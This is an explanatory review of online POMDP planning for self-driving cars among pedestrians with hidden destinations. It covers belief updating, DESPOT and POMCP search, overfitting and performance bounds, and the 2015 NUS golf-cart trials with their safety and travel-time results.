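# Online POMDP planners for self-driving cars among pedestrians with hidden goals: aggression and safety

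## Driving among pedestrians whose destinations are unknown

A self-driving car on a campus plaza or shopping street shares its space with people who don't keep to lanes or signal. Its sensors measure each person's position and walking speed but not their destination, even though the car's best speed often depends on it. Since about 2012, a line of research, much of it from the National University of Singapore, has treated each pedestrian's destination as a hidden variable. Software infers the destination from how the person moves, then searches possible futures several times a second for the car's best acceleration. This work uses the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of acting over time when part of the world's state is hidden.

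### One pedestrian, two destinations

Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, use the example of a single pedestrian to explain the difficulty. A car comes up behind a man walking along the pavement. The car can accelerate and pass him if he stays there, but it should slow down and let him cross if he steps into the road. Suppose the software gives probability 0.51 to staying and 0.49 to crossing. A probability distribution like this, over things the sensors cannot measure, is called a belief.

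One simple rule is to pick the more likely goal and act as though it were certain, which here makes the car accelerate. Soon afterwards the man begins to turn towards the road, the belief moves to (0.35, 0.65), and the same rule makes the car brake. But the car has sped up, and it does not stop in time.

The evidence that reversed the decision was fairly weak. The odds that the pedestrian would cross rose from 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96, to 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the observed movement if he means to cross, divided by its probability if he means to stay. The step was therefore only about 1.9 times as likely (1.86/0.96) from a man about to cross as from one staying on the pavement, who might move the same way to get round a lamp post.

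The inference could have been sound, with both beliefs correct given the evidence at the time. The mistake was using a rule that ignored a possibility because its probability was 49 per cent rather than 51.

### The goal as part of the state

Formally, a POMDP is a tuple (S, A, Z, T, O, R, γ). In the driving version its parts are:

- S, the set of states. A state holds the car's position, heading and speed and, for each pedestrian, a position, a walking speed and a goal g.
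- A, the set of actions. The speed planner of Bai and colleagues has three of them (accelerate, maintain speed, decelerate), and a separate path planner does the steering.
- Z, the set of observations, which contain positions and the car's speed but no goals.
- T(s, a, s′) = p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- O(s′, a, z) = p(z | s′, a), the probability of observing z on arrival in s′.
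- R(s, a), the reward: a number that scores taking action a in state s.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A goal is a place from a short list of candidates, such as the doors around a plaza, and standing still counts as one more goal. Many papers call the goal the pedestrian's intention. Bai and colleagues use a basic model of walking, in which a person moves towards the goal at a constant speed with a little random noise at each step. They also leave out sensor noise because they consider it too small to change the decisions much. Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, still leave it out for a robot in a simulated crowd. They accept that real sensors are noisier, but want to isolate the effect of the hidden goals.

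After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = η · O(s′, a, z) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

Here η is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. When only the goals are hidden, the rule shrinks to one line for each pedestrian:

b′(g) = η · p(x′, y′ | x, y, v, g) · b(g)

The middle term is the probability that someone at (x, y), walking at speed v towards g, would be at (x′, y′) one step later. A goal that makes the observed step likely gains probability, and the others lose it. Gupta and colleagues start every newly seen person with equal probabilities on all the candidate goals, then update them after each observed step.

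Because the rule multiplies, a goal whose probability reaches zero stays at zero, even if the person later heads straight for it. People do change their minds, which this model of walking doesn't allow for, so Bai and colleagues add a small smoothing term that keeps every goal's probability above zero. Recovery can still be slow. A goal whose probability has fallen to 1 per cent needs seven successive steps of evidence as strong as that in the pavement example to return to even odds, which takes more than two seconds if the planner updates its belief three times a second.

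Planners still usually treat other road users' intentions as hidden, but they don't always represent those intentions as places on a map. The planner in *Vec-QMDP* (2026) represents them as whole predicted trajectories. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) uses a short list of intents, each of which a driver can carry out in several ways. For example, a driver may yield by slowing gradually or by braking hard.

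### Policies, values and the belief tree

A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every belief. Its value at a belief b is the total discounted reward that the car can expect if it follows the policy from there:

V_π(b) = E( Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(bₜ)) | b₀ = b )

The best policy is the one with the highest value. A planner can search for it by building a belief tree of possible futures, with the current belief at the root. The root has one branch for each action, and each action has one branch for each observation that might follow. Each action-observation pair leads to a new belief, computed with Bayes' rule, which branches in the same way.

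The pavement example fits in a very small tree if there are only two possible observations, "turning" and "walking straight on". Suppose a man who means to cross is seen turning at the next step with probability 0.6, a figure invented for illustration. The example's ratio of 1.93 then gives a probability of 0.31 for a man who means to stay. Before the car acts, the planner can calculate that the chance of seeing a turn is 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.51 × 0.31, or about 45 per cent, and that a turn would raise the belief in crossing to 0.65. Seeing him walk straight on would lower it to about 0.36. The observation that made accelerating a mistake therefore had close to an even chance from the start, and a search one step deep would have included it.

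The planner computes values from the ends of the tree back to the root with Bellman's equation:

V(b) = maxₐ { Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_z p(z | b, a) V(b′) }

At each belief in its search tree, the planner evaluates each action by averaging over the observations that might follow, then chooses the best one. Where the tree ends, it can estimate later rewards by simulating a default policy, a simple rule such as braking when a pedestrian is near. In online planning, the car then carries out only the first action, receives a real observation, updates the belief and searches again.

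Searching the full belief tree takes a great deal of computation, and the car has only a few tenths of a second to do it. A tree of depth H has on the order of |A|ᴴ|Z|ᴴ beliefs. With just three actions and two observations, that is about 60 million beliefs at depth ten. A real observation contains the positions of a whole crowd, so the number of possible observations is far larger than two.

### What hedging means

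In this literature, hedging means choosing a speed that remains good whichever goal the pedestrian turns out to have. Part of this is comparing expected penalties. In another example with invented figures, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and holding back a penalty of 5. As in the story, a car that accelerates now cannot stop if the man crosses. The expected penalty for accelerating is then 1,000 times the probability that he crosses, or 490 if that probability is 0.49. Accelerating is better only when the probability is below 0.005, so whether he is slightly more or slightly less likely to cross than to stay does not affect the decision.

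The planner also accounts for what later observations will reveal. A car that holds its speed for one more step can still brake if the pedestrian turns, or pass if he doesn't. In Bellman's equation, each possible observation leads to a belief with its own best action, so the value of holding speed includes both responses. Accelerating leads to the same two beliefs about the pedestrian, but if he turns, the car is going too fast for any action to be good. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) describes a car at a junction without signals that slows down at first to learn what the others intend and gets through sooner as a result.

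Methods that need less computation keep only some of the benefits of full POMDP planning. The QMDP approximation, which *Vec-QMDP* uses to gain speed, averages over the possible goals but values each action as though all uncertainty would disappear right after it. As Lauri and colleagues point out, it therefore ignores the value of the information an action provides. Other planners compute a single sequence of actions for the current belief, carry out the first action and then replan. Gupta and colleagues contrast such "open-loop" plans with tree search, which prepares different responses to different human movements. A single fixed sequence must be acceptable whether or not a pedestrian crosses, which can make it more cautious than necessary.

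The pavement example is a stronger argument against planning only for a pedestrian's most likely goal than for using tree search. A fixed rule that slowed the car whenever someone had more than a 5 per cent chance of stepping in front of it would have prevented the same accident without any search. In a dense crowd, though, someone nearly always exceeds that threshold, so a car following the rule would hardly move. If tree search is worth the extra computation, it is because it can avoid much of that delay without making the car less safe.

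### Safety against progress

Designers define good driving through a reward they write by hand. Bai and colleagues give a very large penalty when any pedestrian comes within a small distance of the car, and a large reward for arriving. Each time step below top speed brings a small penalty, which grows as the car goes slower. Each change of speed also brings a penalty, usually a smaller one, to encourage a smooth ride. Among later versions, *PORCA* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2018) makes the collision penalty grow with the car's speed, and Gupta and colleagues waive the penalty for closeness when the robot is standing still, since a stationary robot is not at fault.

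These terms conflict. A parked car runs almost no risk of the large collision penalty but incurs the penalty for slowness at every step. A car at top speed avoids the slowness penalty but is more likely to collide. Because the planner adds everything into one expected total, it will choose a faster action if the added chance of a collision is small enough and the time saved is large enough. The size of the collision penalty therefore determines how much risk the planner will trade for a given saving of time, even if nobody intended it to.

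### Too aggressive, too conservative

A car drives over-aggressively when it goes faster, or closer to people, than the best policy for the same model and reward would. It drives over-conservatively when it slows or stops more than that policy would. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, make a similar comparison when they judge their planning algorithm by its regret, the amount by which its policy falls short of the optimal policy in value. Regret doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, because an over-aggressive car and an over-conservative one may lose the same amount of value.

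Holding the model fixed separates model errors from search errors, which can look the same to onlookers. Suppose the model predicts that everyone walks straight to a goal and nobody steps aside for a car. The best policy under that model may wait a long time behind a group that would in fact have parted. Onlookers would call the car timid, but it is not over-conservative by this definition, because the model is wrong and a faster computer would not help. If a car instead speeds up because its search ended before reaching the futures with a collision in them, the model may be good, and more search could fix the error.

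The papers use the words more loosely. Luo and colleagues call a car aggressive because it holds a constant speed whatever the pedestrians do. In *HyP-DESPOT*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2018) say a planner "drives over-aggressively" when it has sampled too few possible futures, which is close to the sense given here. Nobody can compute the best policy for a real crowd, so evidence of over-aggression has to be indirect. The strongest evidence comes from comparing two planners with the same model and reward, one of which searches more thoroughly. If the more thorough one drives slower and hits fewer people, the other was probably over-aggressive.

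Such comparisons usually use three measures, all of which Cai and colleagues report. The collision rate measures safety, as collisions per time step, trip or unit of distance, depending on the paper. The distance the car covers in a trial measures progress, though other papers use travel time. The number of decelerations measures smoothness, but a car that ignores everyone around it will also brake very little. *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) uses total acceleration to measure smoothness instead.

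## From policies computed in advance to search during the drive (2012 to 2013)

The earliest of these planners did all their searching before the drive. *Intention-Aware Motion Planning* (Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues, 2012) computed a policy for a car meeting a single pedestrian, with an action for every position, speed and belief in its model. During the drive, the car only looked up its next action in that policy.

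### A stored policy for one pedestrian

The model treats everyone's position and speed as known, so the pedestrian's goal is the only hidden part of the state. With four candidate goals, a belief is just four probabilities, which greatly reduces the computation needed to find a policy. Such a model is called a mixed observability Markov decision process.

The solver, SARSOP, works on a sample of the beliefs the car could reach from its starting belief. For each combination of positions and speeds, it stores a set of vectors. Each vector belongs to one action and holds one value for each goal. In the pavement example, suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 5 for holding back. With the value for staying listed first and the value for crossing second, the vector for accelerating is (0, −1000) and the vector for holding back is (−5, −5). The car weights the values in each vector by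 its current belief, adds them, and takes the action with the highest total. At a belief of (0.51, 0.49), accelerating scores −490 and holding back scores −5.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on a grid of one-metre squares, with three speeds (0, 1 and 2 metres per second) and one decision per second. They compared it with a planner that kept the same kind of belief but acted only on the most likely goal, the rule that led to the accident on the pavement. They tuned the rewards so that both planners took about the same time to get past the pedestrian. They counted an accident whenever the car came within a set distance of the pedestrian. Each rate below comes from 4,500 runs.

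| Environment | Noise | Accidents, most likely goal | Accidents, stored policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | none | 4.8% | 0% |
| Zebra crossing | high | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Lane | none | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Lane | high | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Open space | none | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| Open space | high | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Narrow lane | none | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| Narrow lane | high | 4.0% | 3.2% |

The noise was in the car's motion at the zebra crossing and in how people walked elsewhere. Without noise, the stored policy was much safer. The 0.02 per cent in open space is a single accident. With high noise, most of the advantage disappeared. Each of those differences has a standard error of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, so none is strong evidence alone, though all four are in the same direction. In the narrow lane, the stored policy was also slower under high noise, at 21.9 seconds against 18.4.

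One run at the zebra crossing shows how the stored policy avoided accidents. The paths to the two goals overlap for the first five seconds, so the belief is still close to even at that point. The most-likely-goal planner kept its speed, and a second later it could neither stop nor get past in time. The stored policy hedged by accelerating, and cleared the crossing before the pedestrian could reach the car's path.

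Bandyopadhyay, Jie and colleagues (2013), in *Intention-Aware Pedestrian Avoidance*, repeated the comparison in a simulated university quadrangle. The stored policy had accidents in 3.4 per cent of about 4,500 runs, compared with 4.4 per cent for the most-likely-goal planner, and took 9.6 seconds on average, compared with 9.4. They also drove a golf cart over a real campus crossing at up to 2 metres per second. The cart stopped when it detected a new pedestrian, because all goals were equally likely at first. It stayed still while the pedestrian crossed, in case they turned back, and set off again once one goal was likely enough and the pedestrian was well out of its path.

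### Why one policy per pedestrian was not enough

Most crossings have several people on them, and adding them all to one model multiplies the number of states. If one pedestrian has 2,000 combinations of position and goal, six pedestrians have 2,000⁶, or about 6 × 10¹⁹. The best solvers of the time could handle hundreds of thousands of states. Both papers therefore run a separate copy of the one-pedestrian policy for each person, and the car takes the most conservative of the resulting actions. At one point in a parking-lot test with three pedestrians, two of the policies allowed the golf cart to go, but the third, for someone crossing in front, gave "decelerate", so the cart kept its speed down.

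This rule can be too aggressive because each policy accounts only for the risk from its own pedestrian. With the penalties used above, accelerating is the better action whenever one pedestrian's chance of crossing is below 0.005. If ten people each have a chance of 0.004, all ten policies recommend accelerating. Yet the chance that at least one of the ten will cross is about 4 per cent, so the expected penalty is about 39 points, compared with 5 for holding back. Slowing down for one person can also be the wrong response to another, as at the zebra crossing, where the safe move was to get clear. The campus version ranked actions by the car's braking distance, so it always treated a slower action as safer.

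Bai and colleagues name two more limits. A stored policy assumes a fixed environment, so it can't handle an obstacle that appears during the drive unless someone anticipated it. Planning for each pedestrian separately also ignores how pedestrians affect one another. A planner that searches during the drive can start from the people and obstacles currently in front of the car, and it has to find a good action only for the current belief.

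### Planning for a sample of futures

In 2013 Somani, Ye and colleagues published DESPOT (Determinized Sparse Partially Observable Tree), an algorithm that made such a search practical for very large problems. It plans for a limited number of sampled futures instead of all possible ones. Ye and colleagues later improved it.

At each planning step, DESPOT samples K scenarios, each a sequence (s₀, φ₁, φ₂, …). The starting state s₀ is drawn from the current belief and includes a definite goal for every pedestrian. If the belief gives a 49 per cent chance that a man means to cross, he will mean to cross in about 49 of 100 scenarios. The φs are random numbers between 0 and 1 that determine the outcome of every later chance event.

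A deterministic simulator g turns these numbers into events:

(s′, z) = g(s, a, φ)

The same state, action and random number φ always produce the same next state and observation. For a pedestrian, φ = 0.5 might mean walking straight at the goal, and φ = 0.97 might mean veering well to the left. Over many random numbers, the simulator reproduces the probabilities in the POMDP. The planner tests every candidate plan on the same K scenarios, so no plan can look better just because the random numbers gave it more favorable pedestrian movements.

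DESPOT then builds a tree with a branch for every action, but only for observations that occur in the scenarios. Each node keeps a list of the scenarios that pass through it, and their states approximate the belief there. All K scenarios are together at the root, so the car must choose one action that does well across all of them. It can respond differently to two scenarios only after they have produced different observations. The tree therefore retains the hedging described earlier. An older method, hindsight optimisation, plans for each scenario separately, as if the car knew how it would unfold, and averages the results. This overestimates what a car without that knowledge could achieve.

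With 3 actions, 100 observations and a depth of 5, a full belief tree has about (3 × 100)⁵ nodes, or 2.4 trillion. The corresponding DESPOT with K = 100 scenarios has about 3⁵ × 100, or 24,300, because there are 243 possible sequences of five actions and the 100 scenarios can produce at most 100 different sequences of observations under each one.

### Searching until time runs out

Even this tree is often too big to build. Ye and colleagues look up to 90 steps ahead, and three actions over 90 steps give about 10⁴³ action sequences. Their algorithm therefore builds only the promising parts. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each node, and repeats these steps:

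1. Starting at the root, follow the action with the highest upper bound, then the observation whose node has the most uncertainty left to remove, measured by the gap between its bounds. Continue to the edge of the tree.
2. Add the next layer of nodes there, one for each action and each observation that the node's scenarios produce.
3. Give each new node a lower bound by simulating the default policy in its scenarios, and an upper bound from an optimistic estimate.
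4. Carry the new bounds back to the root with Bellman's equation.

The search stops when the gap at the root is small enough or the planning time runs out. The car takes the action with the highest lower bound, unless the default policy alone has a higher estimated value. It then samples new scenarios for the next step.

For driving, Bai and colleagues use a default policy with two distance thresholds. The car accelerates if the nearest pedestrian is beyond the far threshold, decelerates if the pedestrian is inside the near one, and otherwise keeps its speed. *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning* (2022) still uses much the same rule. Bai and colleagues' upper bound assumes the car drives to its destination at top speed with nobody in the way, except in scenarios where it has already hit someone, which receive the collision penalty.

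The default policy matters most when time is short, because it supplies the values at the edge of the search tree. Ye and colleagues tested its influence in Pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the player cannot see where the ghosts are. With one second per move and the simplest upper bound, DESPOT scored 316 points when its default policy was to chase or flee from ghosts, and −82 when it was to always go north. A default policy that performs worse by itself can still lead to a better final result. In Laser Tag, where a robot hunts a moving target, DESPOT scored about −8.5 with a default policy that scored −19.8 alone, which was better than its score with one that scored −10.0 alone.

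Ye and colleagues also prove that, if the upper bounds are valid, a policy chosen by stopping the search early falls short of the best policy in the complete DESPOT by no more than the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds at the root. This guarantee doesn't cover error from sampling only K scenarios. For example, the gap could shrink to zero even if the pedestrian happened to stay on the pavement in all K scenarios.

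### POMCP, the main alternative

The leading online planner before DESPOT was POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010. It also samples states from the belief, but it runs one simulation after another and keeps a running average of each action's results. At each node it adds a bonus to the averages of actions it has seldom tried, then picks the action with the highest total. It does not keep upper and lower bounds. Unlucky early simulations or a poor default policy can make a good action look bad, and in the worst case the search takes an extremely long time to return to it.

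Ye and colleagues built a small problem, Bridge Crossing, to show this. A man in the dark can walk forward ten steps, with a small penalty for each, or call for rescue, with a penalty that starts at 20 and grows the further he has gone. DESPOT found the best plan, which is to keep walking, and scored −7.4. POMCP scored −20, the penalty for calling for rescue at the start.

Results on larger problems are closer, and some of the comparisons are uneven. DESPOT scored 318 on Pocman and POMCP scored 294 when both used the same default policy. DESPOT won by much more in Laser Tag, but POMCP had a cruder default policy there. On the Rock Sample benchmark, Ye and colleagues measured lower scores for POMCP than its creators had reported. They also acknowledge that POMCP is simpler to implement and doesn't spend time computing bounds, as DESPOT does.

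### Overfitting to the scenarios

A plan that is best for K sampled futures may do badly in others. Ye and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that matches its training data too closely. In their example, an adventurer can drive along a row of five cells to a treasure, but each move has an even chance of wrecking his vehicle, which carries a penalty of 10. At every step, a sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time reports the treasure's value. The odds are bad enough that he should stay where he is.

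They built 1,000 complete trees with K = 500 scenarios. When the treasure had two possible values, the computed action was always to stay. When it had 50, the computed action was to drive in about half of the trees. With two possible readings, the scenarios divide into groups of about 250, but with 50 readings, the groups have ten or fewer. In a small group, wrecks may be rare by chance. The planner picks the best action for each group separately, so it drives in the groups with few wrecks and stays put in the others, and its overall estimate is too high.

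A crowd can divide the scenarios much further. Bai and colleagues count about 10³¹ possible observations for a car tracking six pedestrians. A few steps into the tree, many nodes may hold just one scenario, in which each pedestrian has a single goal and a fixed path. From there, the best plan relies on knowing those goals and paths, which no real car would, and it can take the car past pedestrians closer or faster than is wise. This scattering of scenarios also reduced the benefit Cai and colleagues got from running DESPOT in parallel.

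Ye and colleagues' remedy is to charge for complexity. Instead of the estimated value alone, DESPOT maximises

V̂_π(b₀) − λ|π|

where V̂_π(b₀) is the policy's average total reward over the K scenarios and |π| is its size, the number of nodes at which it has an action of its own. The default policy has size zero. Each extra node costs λ, so a planned action must improve on the default policy by enough to pay for itself. The improvement counts in proportion to the share of scenarios that reach the node. Suppose λ is 0.01, the discount factor is 0.95, and 5 of 500 scenarios reach a node at depth ten. One planned action there must then raise the node's estimated value by about 1.7 points. Otherwise DESPOT prunes it and uses the default policy.

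This penalty, known as regularisation, raised the adventurer's average score from −6.06 to 0, the best possible, and the Pocman score from 270 to 318. Ye and colleagues chose λ for each problem by trial runs, and the best value was zero for Rock Sample and Bridge Crossing, which have few observations. In driving, pruning a poorly sampled branch makes the car more cautious if the default policy brakes near people, but less cautious if the default policy is careless. A suitable λ also depends on the scale of the rewards, since 1.7 points is significant in a game with rewards of 10 but trivial beside a collision penalty in the thousands.

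A planner can overfit to an inaccurate model as well as to a small sample. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural-network policies of increasing size to land a simulated spacecraft, using a learned, imperfect model of its motion. Larger policies kept scoring better in the model, but beyond about 250 hidden units they did worse in the actual environment. DESPOT's size penalty might also give some protection against a poor pedestrian model, although Ye and colleagues' proofs assume the model is right.

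### What the guarantee is worth

Ye and colleagues derive the size penalty from a bound on how far the estimates can mislead. With probability at least 1 − τ, every policy π from the tree satisfies

V_π(b₀) ≥ [(1 − α)/(1 + α)] · V̂_π(b₀) − [R_max / ((1 + α)(1 − γ))] · [ln(4/τ) + |π| ln(K D |A| |Z|)] / (αK)

Here V_π(b₀) is the policy's true value, D is the depth of the tree, and α is any number between 0 and 1. The proof starts with a standard bound on how far the average of K samples can differ from the true value for one policy. It then accounts for the number of policies of each size, because with more candidates, one is more likely to look good by luck. The error therefore grows with |π|. A second theorem shows that, given enough scenarios, the policy with the best penalised score does nearly as well as any small policy.

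The bound depends on the number of observations only through a logarithm, which is useful for crowds. Going from 100 observations to 10³¹ multiplies the error by less than six if the policy stays the same size. But a policy that responds to many different observations needs many nodes, so in practice its size would probably grow too.

The bound is also proportional to R_max, the largest reward. Ye and colleagues add a constant to all rewards to make them non-negative, so a large penalty raises R_max as much as a large reward would. As an invented driving example, suppose the collision penalty is 2,000 and the other rewards are small enough to ignore, so that R_max is 2,000. Let K = 100, D = 90, γ = 0.95, τ = 0.05 and α = 0.5, with 3 actions, 100 observations and a policy of only ten nodes.

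- The logarithm is ln(100 × 90 × 3 × 100), or about 14.8. Ten times that, plus ln(4/0.05), is about 152.5.
- Dividing by αK = 50 gives 3.05.
- The factor in front is 2,000/(1.5 × 0.05), or about 26,700, so the error term is about 81,000 points.
- The highest possible value of any policy is 2,000/0.05, or 40,000.

Even if a policy performs perfectly in all 100 scenarios, the bound guarantees only that its true value is above 40,000/3 − 81,000, or about −68,000. Shifted rewards are never negative, so every policy already has a value of at least zero, even one that drives into the crowd. The bound is therefore uninformative, and with these figures no other choice of α would change that.

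The bound improves slowly as the number of scenarios, K, grows. With the best α, the bound for this policy first rises above zero at a K of about 700. Reducing the guaranteed loss to 5 points, the amount lost by holding back once in the pavement example, would take a K of roughly 200 billion. Doubling the penalty would roughly quadruple this second figure but leave the first unchanged, because the best possible value would double too.

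Worst-case bounds are often far more pessimistic than actual performance, and DESPOT did well in Ye and colleagues' experiments with K = 500, and with K = 100 on Pocman. These results are only partial evidence about driving. The worst event in Pocman, being caught by a ghost, loses the player 100 points, ten times the reward for a food pellet, and it happens often enough to appear in many scenarios. In driving, the penalty for a collision can be hundreds of times larger than the penalty for slowing down, and a collision that occurs in none of the K scenarios has no effect on the chosen speed.

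## A golf cart that plans three times a second in a crowd (2015)

Bai and colleagues used DESPOT to control the speed of a golf cart on a busy plaza at the National University of Singapore. The plaza is about 70 by 60 metres, and people cross it on their way to offices, shops, restaurants and a bus stop. The cart detected them with a laser scanner with a 30-metre range and a 180-degree field of view, and checked the detections with a cheap webcam. One four-core computer did all the tracking and planning, and the speed planner had to produce an action every third of a second.

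### Steering and speed

DESPOT reduces computation by sampling observations, but its tree still has a branch for every action. The cart could choose among 37 changes of direction at each step, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. Combining these with three speed actions gives 111 actions, or about 1.4 million possible sequences over three steps, compared with 27 for speed alone.

Bai and colleagues therefore left steering to a separate path planner and used the POMDP only for speed. This also let them test the two parts independently. Cai (2014), in *Online POMDP Planning For Vehicle Navigation In Densely Populated Area*, a master's thesis on an earlier version of the system, adds that a POMDP planner in charge of steering would struggle to produce a smooth path. (Shaojun Cai was the second author of the 2015 paper. A different Cai led the work on *HyP-DESPOT*.)

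The path planner uses hybrid A*, a search algorithm that builds a path from short segments a car can actually drive, here 0.6 metres long. It looks for the path ρ with the lowest cost:

C(ρ) = Σᵢ λⁱ [ C_st(xᵢ, yᵢ) + C_ped(xᵢ, yᵢ) + C_sm(ρ, i) ]

The three terms penalise fixed obstacles, pedestrians and sharp bends. The factor λ, which is at most 1, gives less weight to points further along the path, because the cart will have replanned before it reaches them. If a pedestrian's goal is very uncertain, the planner spreads the penalty over a wide area around the person. Otherwise it places the penalty along the person's most likely route.

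The pedestrian cost doesn't account for time, so the path planner may avoid a spot that will be empty when the cart arrives. The speed planner can't change the path, so it can hedge only by changing the cart's speed. A rebuilt version of this design in *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning* took longer to cross simulated crowds than planners that also steered, mainly because it kept slowing or stopping.

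### Goals that change during the drive

Each pedestrian on the plaza had six possible goals: five places (A to E) and standing still (F). To keep the computation manageable, the speed planner considered only the six nearest people. It planned up to 90 steps ahead. If each step lasts as long as a planning cycle, that is 30 seconds, or 45 metres at the cart's top speed of 1.5 metres per second.

Within a search, each simulated pedestrian keeps the same goal and walks straight towards it. The planner therefore never simulates someone stopping halfway across the plaza, or standing still for a while and then setting off. The belief tracker handles such changes between searches by updating the goal probabilities and applying the smoothing term. It estimates walking speed more crudely, as an average of recent speeds weighted towards the latest.

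Detection errors could also disturb the beliefs. Cai found that when two people close together swapped places, the tracker sometimes swapped their identities, so the system assigned each person the other's probable goals. New observations corrected the mistake after three to five steps, or 1 to 1.7 seconds at three steps a second.

Reducing the randomness in the walking model was enough to make the cart bolder, without changing the search or the reward. In one setting, Cai made a pedestrian's most likely direction only about ten times as likely as the least likely one, and the cart kept well away from people. In another, the two most likely directions had more than 80 per cent of the probability. The cart then drove more like an ordinary driver, but it coped badly when curious people jumped in front of it to see what it would do. More computation would not have corrected this, because the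 model gave too low a probability to people jumping in front of carts.

### A phone call and a crowd

In one test on the plaza, the cart had estimated that a man was walking towards D or E when he slowed down and stopped to make a phone call. The probability that he was standing still rose until it was the most likely of the six possibilities. The cart slowed down anyway, and accelerated past him only after that probability had risen further. In what appears to be the same encounter, Cai reports that the cart was accelerating at the start, holding its speed at 3 seconds, slowing at 6, stopped by 9 and driving past the man at 12.

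The reward values in the thesis help explain the caution. The penalty for hitting someone is 1,000 points multiplied by the cart's speed, and each change of speed loses 10 points. Reaching the destination earns 500 points, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. If the destination is ten one-second steps away, arriving one step later loses about 15 points, so slowing down briefly and speeding up again loses roughly 35 in all. A collision at 1 metre per second loses 1,000, so the slowdown is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of such a collision by more than about 3.5 percentage points. Even when the most likely of a pedestrian's six possible goals would keep them out of the cart's way, the other five can easily leave more risk than that.

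A planner that acted only on the most likely goal would have accelerated as soon as standing still became the man's most likely goal. A simple distance rule might also have stopped the cart for him, but Cai points out that the cart could then have waited behind him until he moved away. Because it inferred his goal, the cart could set off again while he was still standing there.

Bai and colleagues also describe a drive among almost 30 people. At one point, the cart slowed because several people nearby were heading across its path. At another, just as many people were nearby, but they were walking away from the path, so the cart kept its speed. Distance alone would not have distinguished these two situations. Later, most of the crowd was on one side of the plaza, and the path planner chose a new route through the emptier part.

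The planner worked as intended in these episodes, but they don't show how often it did better than a simpler controller would have. Nobody could repeat the same encounters in a real crowd to test another controller.

### The comparison in simulation

For that comparison, Bai and colleagues built a simulator with the same map and replayed the recorded movements of people on the plaza. In more than 10,000 trials, they compared the POMDP speed planner with a reactive controller, the two-threshold distance rule that DESPOT used as its default policy. The rest of the system was the same for both.

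| | Near-miss risk | Travel time (s) | Total acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP planner | 0.0043 ± 0.0013 | 38.57 ± 0.16 | 6.31 ± 0.03 |
| Reactive controller | 0.0192 ± 0.0021 | 48.43 ± 0.27 | 7.85 ± 0.03 |

A near miss means the cart came within 0.5 metres of someone while moving faster than 1 metre per second. Total acceleration is the sum of the sizes of all speed changes in a trip, whether the cart speeds up or slows down. The planner had less than a quarter of the controller's risk, took 20 per cent less time and had lower total acceleration. If the margins are standard errors, the difference in risk is about six times its own standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

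Here the planner was both safer and faster than the distance rule, though most ways of making a car safer also make it slower. The planner probably did better on both because the distance rule is sometimes too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough. The rule slows the car down for people who are nearby but walking away, and speeds it up when the nearest person is far off, even if that person is about to cross.

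The reactive controller was a weak baseline, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. They report results for only one version of it and don't give its distance thresholds, which strongly affect its speed. In Cai's simulations, a similar rule was faster than the POMDP planner but still less safe. On a simulated plaza with 50 people, the rule took 25.3 seconds and had an accident rate of 14.5 per cent, while the planner took 29.5 seconds and had a rate of 7.8 per cent. On a straight lane with seven people, the rule's accident rate was 9.4 per cent over 4,000 runs, not clearly different from the 8.7 per cent of a controller that picked its actions at random over the same number of runs.

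Cai also compared DESPOT with stronger planners, adjusting the rewards so that their travel times were close to DESPOT's. On the same crowded plaza, the accident rate was 11.2 per cent for a policy computed in advance, 10.8 per cent for a QMDP policy and 7.8 per cent for DESPOT. This is better evidence for searching during the drive, because DESPOT's lower rate did not come from driving more slowly. But the other two policies handled each pedestrian separately and assumed a simplified layout of goals, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the search. POMCP, which also searched during the drive, had a rate of 8.2 per cent, too close to DESPOT's to separate the two.

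The recorded pedestrians in the 2015 simulation avoided one another, as they had when they were recorded, but they never reacted to the simulated cart. Real people often step aside, so the simulation probably has more near misses than the same driving would cause on the plaza. The planner's model also assumes that people ignore the cart, so it was more accurate in the simulation than it would be on the plaza.

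Luo and colleagues later tested a planner with the same straight-walking model, and a distance rule of the same kind, among 150 simulated people who did make way. Neither hit anyone in the trials that reached the goal. In those trials, the planner took 105 seconds on average, compared with 183 for the rule. The time saved was therefore not just due to simulating pedestrians who never react, but without any collisions to compare, the test provides little evidence about which was safer.

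### What kept the real cart safe

Cai reports that the golf cart never hit anyone in the real experiments. It is hard to tell how much the planner contributed to this, because the cart was slow and had an emergency brake.

The planner's "decelerate" action reduces speed by 0.5 metres per second every second. From speed v, with deceleration a, the stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 1.5² / (2 × 0.5) = 2.25 metres

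Stopping takes three seconds, or nine "decelerate" actions in a row. The cart travels 0.5 metres during each planning cycle. If someone turns towards the cart just after a search has begun, it may have to finish that search and complete another before it starts to brake. The cart then travels between 2.75 and 3.25 metres in total before it stops, not counting any delay in the sensors and brakes.

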